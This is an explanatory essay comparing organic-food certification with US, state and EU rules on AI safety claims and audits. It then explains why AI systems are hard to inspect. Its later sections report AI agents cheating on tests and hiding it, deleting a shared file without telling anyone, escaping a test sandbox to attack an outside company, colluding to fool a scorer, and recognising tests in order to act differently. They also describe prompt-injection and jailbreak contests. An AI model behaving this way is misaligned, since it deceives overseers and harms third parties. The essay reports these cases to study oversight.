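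Several states are now testing how far deception law reaches. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

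If one of these cases reaches judgment, a court may have to decide how many harmful answers, among a vast number of harmless ones, make it misleading to call a chatbot safe. If OpenAI settles, that question will stay open, and the settlement's terms will bind only OpenAI.

Officials who challenge an AI company's use of the word "safe" have to prove that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and they have to do it again for every company. Enforcing the organic label is simpler. When a large farm sells uncertified lettuce as organic, USDA only has to show that the farm wasn't certified, not that any shopper was misled or that the farm used a forbidden spray.

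### False statements about catastrophic risk

California has a stricter rule for the most severe risks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

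A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer would probably break the rule if it hid bad test results and announced that its model could not help anyone make such a weapon. Calling the same model "safe for teenagers" would not break the rule, even if the model harmed many teenagers in separate incidents.

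SB 53 punishes some false statements about safety, whether made in interviews, advertisements or official reports, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Only the state attorney general can sue. Unlike OFPA, the Act sets no standard that a company must meet before it makes a claim.

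### Certification marks

A private organisation can protect its own safety mark as a certification mark under federal trademark law. A certification mark, such as the UL mark on electrical goods, is a name or logo that its owner lets other businesses use if their goods meet the owner's standard. The owner writes the standard, and the trademark office does not judge how demanding it is.

Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, a business harmed by a certification mark can ask to have it canceled if the owner does not control how others use it. The owner can also lose the mark by refusing to certify a product that meets the standard, or by selling goods that carry the mark. An AI developer therefore could not own a safety certification mark and put it on its own models.

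The owner of a certification mark has a limited duty to police its use. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to cancel the UL mark, holding that an owner need only take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled. Trademark law sets no inspection schedule like the yearly one for organic farms, and usually only a competitor that can afford lawyers will challenge a neglected mark. The owner may also loosen the standard, as long as it applies the new one evenly.

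Even if an organisation registered a certification mark, anyone could still call their AI system "safe". The trademark office normally refuses to register words that merely describe a product, so the organisation could protect a distinctive logo but not the phrase "safe AI".

### California regulates the auditors

California has begun to regulate the people who check AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

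SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organization (IVO). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for choosing IVOs. Applicants must show they have the expertise and explain which tests and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account misrepresentations in its reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

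AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI product needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must tell the state which standards they apply and display their registration number in advertisements for covered audits.

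| | OFPA | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law reserves | The word "organic" | From 2029, the business of covered AI audits |
| Standard for the product | USDA writes one | None |
| Approval of the checkers | USDA accredits certifiers | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors |
| Duty to be checked | Yes, for most sellers who use the word | None |
| Who pays | The farm, through set fees | The developer, at market rates that may not depend on the result |
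| Results | The public can see certificates and test results | The auditor reports to the developer |
| Official backing | A federal seal | The state disclaims any endorsement |

The most important difference is that California has no standard for the AI system itself. Each IVO uses its own methods, which the agency reviews when deciding whether to designate the IVO. Two competent IVOs could therefore disagree about the same model because they tested for different things.

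Registration under AB 1405 is a lighter form of approval than accreditation. An auditor must describe its services and explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy, but the bill does not require the state to test its competence first. The auditor must also follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, but many questions about AI safety do not have such standards yet.

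The US organic program and SB 813 both let a business pay its own inspector. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but an AI developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different auditor the next year. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported far fewer violations when plants chose and paid them directly. The risk may be greater in AI than in farming, because organic certifiers have many clients, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. An auditor that specialises in those models could lose much of its income by losing one client.

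AB 1405's rules on past and future employment are looser than OFPA's, which disqualify a certifier that has ever had a commercial interest in the farm. Under AB 1405, an auditing firm may not audit its own work or assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the developer with material responsibility for the matter under audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

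This leniency has a practical reason. Many of the people who understand advanced AI models well enough to audit them have worked for the companies that build them, so a lifetime ban like OFPA's could leave too few auditors. But an auditor who hopes to be hired by the developer has a reason to please it. A waiting period after the audit would have reduced that temptation without shrinking the pool of auditors much.

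AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This requirement would be useful in any label regime. However, the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

### The auditor's title and the word "safe"

The two laws give some protection to the auditor's status but almost none to the word "safe". SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated, but it does not forbid other firms to use the name. AB 1405 bans unregistered firms from selling covered audits, but the sanction it describes is removal from the registry, which would not affect a firm that never registered.

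Deception law would probably fill this gap. A firm that falsely claimed to be a designated IVO would be making the same kind of false claim Truly Organic made when it altered another company's certificate. California's attorney general can also use the state's general unfair competition law against unlawful business practices, which would include selling unregistered audits.

Suppose that in 2030 a toy company pays an unregistered consultant to chat with its talking bear for a week, then prints "independently verified safe AI" on the box. AB 1405 would not apply if the consultant did not assess controls that state law requires, because the test would not be a covered audit. SB 813 would not apply either, because the consultant never claimed to be an IVO. The attorney general's office would have to argue that the phrase misled parents, just as it would have before 2026.

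A careful competitor could pay an IVO to examine its bear thoroughly and publish the report, but the first company could imitate any word or seal the competitor put on its box. Parents comparing the two boxes would have to know what an IVO is and look up the auditor.

Both laws also require the state to publish disclaimers. Under SB 813, the agency's website must state that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, and under AB 1405 it must state that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor. These disclaimers are accurate, since the state will not have tested any model. They might also prevent a mistake like that of shoppers who thought organic food was free of residues, but few buyers of AI products will read a state agency's page about auditors.

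### How SB 813 lost its reward for taking part

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney had turned it into an AI bill that offered developers a large reward for getting certified.

Under that version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence against a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the April 29, 2025 hearing, *SB 813* (2025).

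The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The company would have had a reason not to investigate the dangers, since knowing about them might make its misconduct look intentional. The analysis also warns that competition for clients would tempt certifiers to lower their standards.

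Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI was changing too fast for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. Opponents included business groups and lawyers who sue businesses. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a developer could already tell a court it had followed a certifier's standards. The group said the court could take good standards as the measure of reasonable care, and that a developer did not deserve protection for following poor ones.

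McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. Later versions removed the presumption too.

| Version of SB 813 | State body in charge | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took due care |
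| First version with IVOs | New AI commission | No special effect |
| July 2026 committee version | New AI commission | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

The Legislature had good reason to drop the full defence. A certificate that cancels liability is worth a great deal, and the more a certificate is worth, the more a careless developer will pay for a lenient certifier. The presumption was easier to justify because an injured person could overcome it with evidence. The clause in the enacted law adds little, since, according to the Consumer Attorneys, courts could already consider such evidence.

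The bill also lost a provision closer to an organic standard. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the version before the Assembly in summer 2026 would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already required, and an "advanced safety standard" would have been for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, reliability and security. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thought this would give better developers "a credible way to show it".

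That proposal did not reserve the word "safe" either, and its authors already planned to disclaim state endorsement. But a developer could have claimed to meet California's advanced standard, and anyone could have checked the claim against a published text. The enacted law omits the commission and the two levels of standard. It directs the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the Legislature.

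Organic farmers accept inspection because it lets them use a word that other farmers may not use, and usually charge a higher price. An AI developer that hires an IVO gets no exclusive word and no legal shield. It may still win customers' trust, which the Senate analysis suggested could be enough of a reward. That might work with hospitals or banks, which can read an audit report before signing a contract. It is less likely to work with the general public, because careless competitors can keep using the same language. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and its success will depend on how many developers take part.

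### Objections from business

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field the commission would have covered. Established standards bodies spend years gathering the views of thousands of specialists. The chamber also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the commission would have to follow the normal rules on public notice and comment.

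The history of organic food supports the second complaint, since the changes people resented most were often made without giving them a chance to comment. The first complaint is weaker, because a small board can work if others do the research, as technical panels can for the National Organic Standards Board. The Legislature eventually dropped the commission and required working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. This answered the chamber's objection but left California without a body responsible for writing the standard.

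The chamber, the technology trade group TechNet and two other associations made a broader objection in a letter against AB 1405, saying that the existing system of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards and too few resources for complex audits. The Business Software Alliance, which represents business software makers, has also resisted mandatory outside audits while standards are immature, and prefers that companies do their own assessments.

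The letter is right that the AI auditing profession is young. Organic certifiers already largely agreed on what to look for when Congress passed OFPA, but AI auditors have no such shared practice. This is a better argument against requiring audits immediately than against registering auditors. The letter also called for auditors to be independent, bound by standards and accountable for misconduct, and AB 1405 has rules on all three, although its standards depend on what the industry develops. Self-assessment would avoid the shortage of auditors, but developers would be judging their own products.

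TechNet also warned that developers would face conflicting rules, because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes. The organic industry had the same problem before 1990 and asked Congress for one national standard. Conflicting state schemes do less damage while they are voluntary, because developers can ignore the ones they dislike. They could still confuse customers if a model passed an audit in one state and failed in another.

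### Illinois makes audits compulsory

California's legislators have tried several times to require outside audits of AI. Earlier versions of SB 53 required yearly audits of large developers, and earlier versions of SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, required regular audits. Both requirements were removed before the bills became law. According to the Assembly analysis, California had not enacted an independent audit requirement for AI by July 2026, though bills then pending on companion chatbots would have created one.

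Illinois did so that month, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. StateScoop reports that the act requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The bill the legislature sent to Pritzker applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Assembly analysis says the bill gave auditors access to all the materials they reasonably needed and required developers to publish a high-level summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

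The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. If the developer's framework requires testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that the tests took place. A developer that follows a modest framework can therefore get a better report than one that sometimes fails to follow an ambitious framework. "We passed our Illinois audit" would be a claim about process that customers could easily mistake for a claim that the model is safe.

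A large AI developer has to undergo the Illinois audit even if it never mentions safety, whereas a farm can avoid organic inspection by giving up the word "organic". The Illinois rule is sensible for risks to bystanders, who are in danger however the product is advertised. But it does little to protect the word "safe", because a smaller developer can call its model safe without any audit.

### The FRONTIER Act

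A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create national rules for the same companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026. By early September it had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large frontier developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also need an IVO, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. This second requirement would apply to developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

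The IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide bad findings. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, similar to the rechecks in the Gujarat experiment.

The IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A dangerous model could therefore pass if its expected benefits were large enough. That may be a reasonable rule for a regulator, but a customer told that a model had passed would probably assume the danger was small.

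An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the test, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This is harsher than OFPA, which punishes certifiers for false or negligent approvals. But the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since one disaster could cost more than the firm is worth. The protection would also stop people harmed by a careless assessment from suing the IVO for compensation, leaving loss of the licence as the main deterrent to carelessness.

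The early version of SB 813 gave developers a reason to seek certification by offering them legal protection. The FRONTIER Act's assessments are compulsory, so no such incentive is needed. Its sections on transparency and verification do not create a seal or restrict who may use any particular word, so a very large developer could advertise a good report in any terms that deception law allows.

The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements that a developer knowingly makes in the report it must publish with a new model, so it would not apply to a misleading interview or advertisement. According to a BillTrack50 summary, the bill would also override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting but leave states their consumer protection powers. Suits like those against OpenAI could therefore probably continue, but SB 53's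 wider ban on misleading statements might not survive, depending on how courts read that part of the bill.

### The White House deadlines

Six companies have also promised to hire auditors, though no law requires it. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

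On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). So the companies will choose their auditors before they have settled the standards for the controls. USDA, by contrast, published the organic rule before sellers had to comply with it. The auditors will start work about a year before California's criteria for IVOs are due and two years before the state's registration rule applies.

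Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". A company that missed the December deadline would break a promise but not necessarily a law. However, if it falsely told customers that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The companies agreed to the deadlines in public, which makes delay embarrassing, and the deadlines will produce audits sooner than a bill that is still in committee. But the accord covers only the six companies that signed it, so any other developer can still advertise safe AI without an auditor.

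### Europe's CE mark

The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to carry the CE mark, by which the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider checks its own compliance without outside inspection. Some biometric systems are an exception, as are AI components of products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. EU law forbids companies to misuse the CE mark but does not reserve the word "safe", so a provider of an ordinary chatbot can make safety claims without the mark, subject to the rules on misleading advertising. The mark also cannot set careful companies apart as the organic label can, because every high-risk system on the market must have it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems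 to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

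## Why is an AI system harder to inspect than a farm?

The audits that Illinois requires and the White House accord promises are useful only if an outsider can examine an AI system and learn something reliable about it. Organic inspectors miss some cheats, but they know what to look for. Five features of farming make it possible to check whether a farm follows the organic rules.

- Farmers use a limited number of inputs, and the rules settle which ones they may use.
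- Most questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether anyone sprayed a field with a prohibited herbicide in the past three years.
- Farms change slowly, so what an inspector sees in July is still largely true in September.
- The quantities in the records have to add up, because a farm cannot sell more corn than it grew or bought.
- The crop grows the same way whether or not an inspector is there.

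Farmers may behave differently on inspection day, which is one reason certifiers make some visits without warning, but an inspector's presence doesn't change the corn. AI systems have few of the features that make a farm easier to inspect.

### Nobody has a list of dangerous ingredients

The ingredients of an AI model include its training text, practice tasks and feedback. Congress could ban arsenic from organic fields because it is poisonous on every farm. Little in a model's training data is harmful in every use. A microbiology textbook helps a model answer a student's questions, and may also help it answer someone who wants to grow a pathogen. Removing the book would make both answers worse, and the model might still infer the information from other sources.

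Some ingredients do look harmful in themselves. Developers often train models by rewarding high scores on tasks, so a model can learn to fool the scoring system instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a finding Anthropic published in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A standard could therefore forbid training tasks with scorers that a model can fool. But while an inspector can identify a drum of herbicide by its label, a faulty scorer looks like a sound one until somebody finds the loophole, and by then a model may already have learned to use it.

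NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". Most of those criteria don't exist yet for AI safety. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of IVOs, admits in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". Hadfield proposes licensing private verifiers now, so that they have the money and staff to develop the tests.

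### Yes-or-no questions turn into rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often AI agents cheat, where an agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The results ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

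Every model cheated sometimes, so none could have earned a label that required no cheating. A label that tolerated some cheating would need a limit. If the limit were 5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed, because it cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. But the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the model might fail if Gray Swan repeated the test. The organic programme also has a numerical limit, for pesticide residue, but a laboratory can measure the residue in an apple directly, while Gray Swan has to estimate how often a model cheats from a sample of runs.

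The ranking also depends on the hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it still faces some of the pressures on a certifier.

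Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. The agent that deleted the file may have been careless rather than deceptive. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that the people and AI models who usually judge such cases can be unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method is reliable for the planted loopholes but can't find others, just as a laboratory test for one pesticide may not detect another.

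Testers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searched records of their past tests for cheating by AI models. Human reviewers confirmed every case NIST reported, but NIST warns that its search tool may have missed others, and that the figures show what the tool detected rather than how any model behaves in general.

Questioning the model doesn't help much either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Organic farmers can also lie in their yearly declarations, but they risk prosecution if they do.

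### The same model in different hands

An AI model's behaviour depends on who is using it, what tools it has and what safeguards surround it, whereas an organic carrot stays organic whoever buys it.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Baek, Noh and colleagues at the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes looked at agents that can read and send sensitive information. Much earlier research concerned attackers who trick an agent into handing over data, but they point out that an agent can also leak data while carrying out a harmless request. Suppose a manager asks an agent to send a client a project summary, and the agent includes staff salaries from the same folder. The danger depends partly on which folders the agent can open and whom it can email, and an auditor who tested only the model would see neither.

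An AI system's behaviour depends just as much on its users. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people sent models 5.7 million messages, trying to get past their safeguards. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts, but only 1,179 people had any success. An auditor with the skills of the other 74 per cent could have honestly reported that every attack failed.

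Attacks on the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance, 1,000 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In an earlier contest, 464 testers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that every model was hijacked at least once.

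The auditor must also decide whether to test with the safeguards on. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Such tests show what could happen if someone got around the safeguards. A test with the safeguards on is closer to what customers will see. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

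Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that most evaluators test models rather than the systems companies build from them. For a talking toy, that would mean testing the language model inside it and ignoring the toy's filters, its microphone and what a five-year-old might ask it. Testing every finished product would be more informative but would take far more auditors. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for every AI system, because companies may put AI into almost everything.

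### New models arrive faster than audits

A yearly inspection suits a farm, but AI developers may replace a product within months. Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated November 17, 2026, less than 11 weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

A new version can behave better or worse than the old one. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in a simulated cybersecurity test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had again turned off the filters designed to block this behaviour, so its result does not directly contradict OpenAI's description of Astra as safer than Sol. But anyone who had relied on the earlier models' results would have underestimated the new model's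 tendency to attack.

Thorough audits are slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is slightly longer than the gap between the two Astra models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models as they were on July 15 and came out 16 weeks later, on November 5.

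The pace of change may also be rising. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If the central estimate is right, a yearly audit of Anthropic would have to cover about twice as much change as it would have before.

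Developers can also change a model's instructions or filters without giving it a new name, and customers use it in ways nobody tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI with medicines, whose side effects regulators keep tracking after approval, and argue that the United States has no comparable general system for AI failures.

### Records with nothing to balance

The mass balance works on a farm because corn cannot appear from nowhere. But a developer can easily copy a forbidden document into the training data without removing it from anywhere else.

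Computing power is the closest equivalent to bushels. A data centre has a known number of chips, and each can do only so much work in an hour. An auditor could compare that capacity with the computing the developer reports and look for undeclared training runs. METR reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute, but to measure the pace of progress, not to catch hidden training. Even a perfect match would show only how much training took place, not what the model learned.

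Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which may show, for example, why an agent deleted another team's file. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that this record is becoming less informative. Lindsey worries that more of the models' reasoning will not appear in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the text is then like an organic inspector whose farmer records fewer and fewer of the substances used on the field.

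### Models that have seen the test, or recognise it

Organic farmers can study the inspection criteria freely because they pass by following the rules. AI developers, however, train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. A model trained on those answers can score well without having the quality the test is supposed to measure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. As a result, outsiders cannot judge whether the items are fair, whereas anyone can read the organic rules.

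Agents can also look for answers during a test. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their closed system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages to find ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The test therefore harmed a company that had no part in it, which is not a risk when a laboratory tests lettuce for pesticide.

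Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models are increasingly able to detect testing and adjust their behaviour. Good results may then show only how a model acts under observation. The problem is likely to be worst for the most capable models, which also most need checking. They add that METR no longer considers testing before release sufficient by itself.

AISI's simulated attacks may also overstate how dangerous GPT-6 Astra is in practice, because a model that recognises a simulation might do things there that it would not do to a real company. An auditor who sees only the model's behaviour cannot easily tell whether the test overstates or understates the danger.

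One way around this would be to look inside the model. Lindsey's team develops tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which could reveal reasoning the model never writes down. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has also moved away from its older goal of fully explaining how models work. For now, the tools can give an investigator leads, but a model could still have problems even if an auditor found nothing suspicious with them.

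### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor solves all these problems and runs *n* tests, and the model passes every one. If the model fails each task independently with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

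Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, an auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is probably under 1 in 1,000. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could still fail as many as 1,000 times daily.

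| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Whether any of these rates is acceptable depends on how harmful the failure is. People can tolerate 1,000 rude answers a day, but even one answer that helps somebody make a biological weapon may be unacceptable.

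The calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is rarely true. An auditor usually writes a limited number of scenarios and runs each many times, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra is an average over 25 scenarios. A model would get the same score if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see a rate of cheating far above the average.

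Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent runs would give the same information. For *n* runs in total, with *m* per scenario, this effective number of runs is about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike the runs of a scenario are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Suppose an auditor records 3,000 clean runs, 120 for each of 25 scenarios. If ρ is only 0.1, they are equivalent to about 233 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. That would allow 13,000 failures a day instead of 1,000. If every run of a scenario turned out the same way, the auditor would have only 25 independent results, and the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent.

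The bound also applies only to the kind of task the auditor tested. Everyone in Gray Swan's November contest was trying to break the models, so the 2.8 per cent success rate would greatly overstate the danger from ordinary users, while a test of routine requests would understate the danger from attackers. Auditors could draw a random sample of real conversations instead, but those are private, and the most dangerous requests are so rare that the sample might not contain any. Organic certifiers also test samples for residue, but they can take them from the crops farmers sell.

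### Who gets inside, and who can redact

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems if they see a developer's internal records as well as the finished model. The best-documented case is METR's work at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and office space and can use internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

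METR's assessment, published on November 5, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and reviewed internal data. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, so METR did not depend directly on fees the way organic certifiers do.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can see much less than METR did. The assessment states that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help its competitors, which is a reasonable commercial concern because the assessment was about how quickly its research was advancing. But outsiders have to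 trust METR's judgement, much as shoppers trust a certifier. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Redactions do not always matter this much. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) found five redactions and thought that publishing the missing text would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and except where it notes otherwise, none of them withheld anything else important to its conclusions.

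Anthropic's October announcement describes narrower redaction rights than METR reported in November. It says Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. The assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

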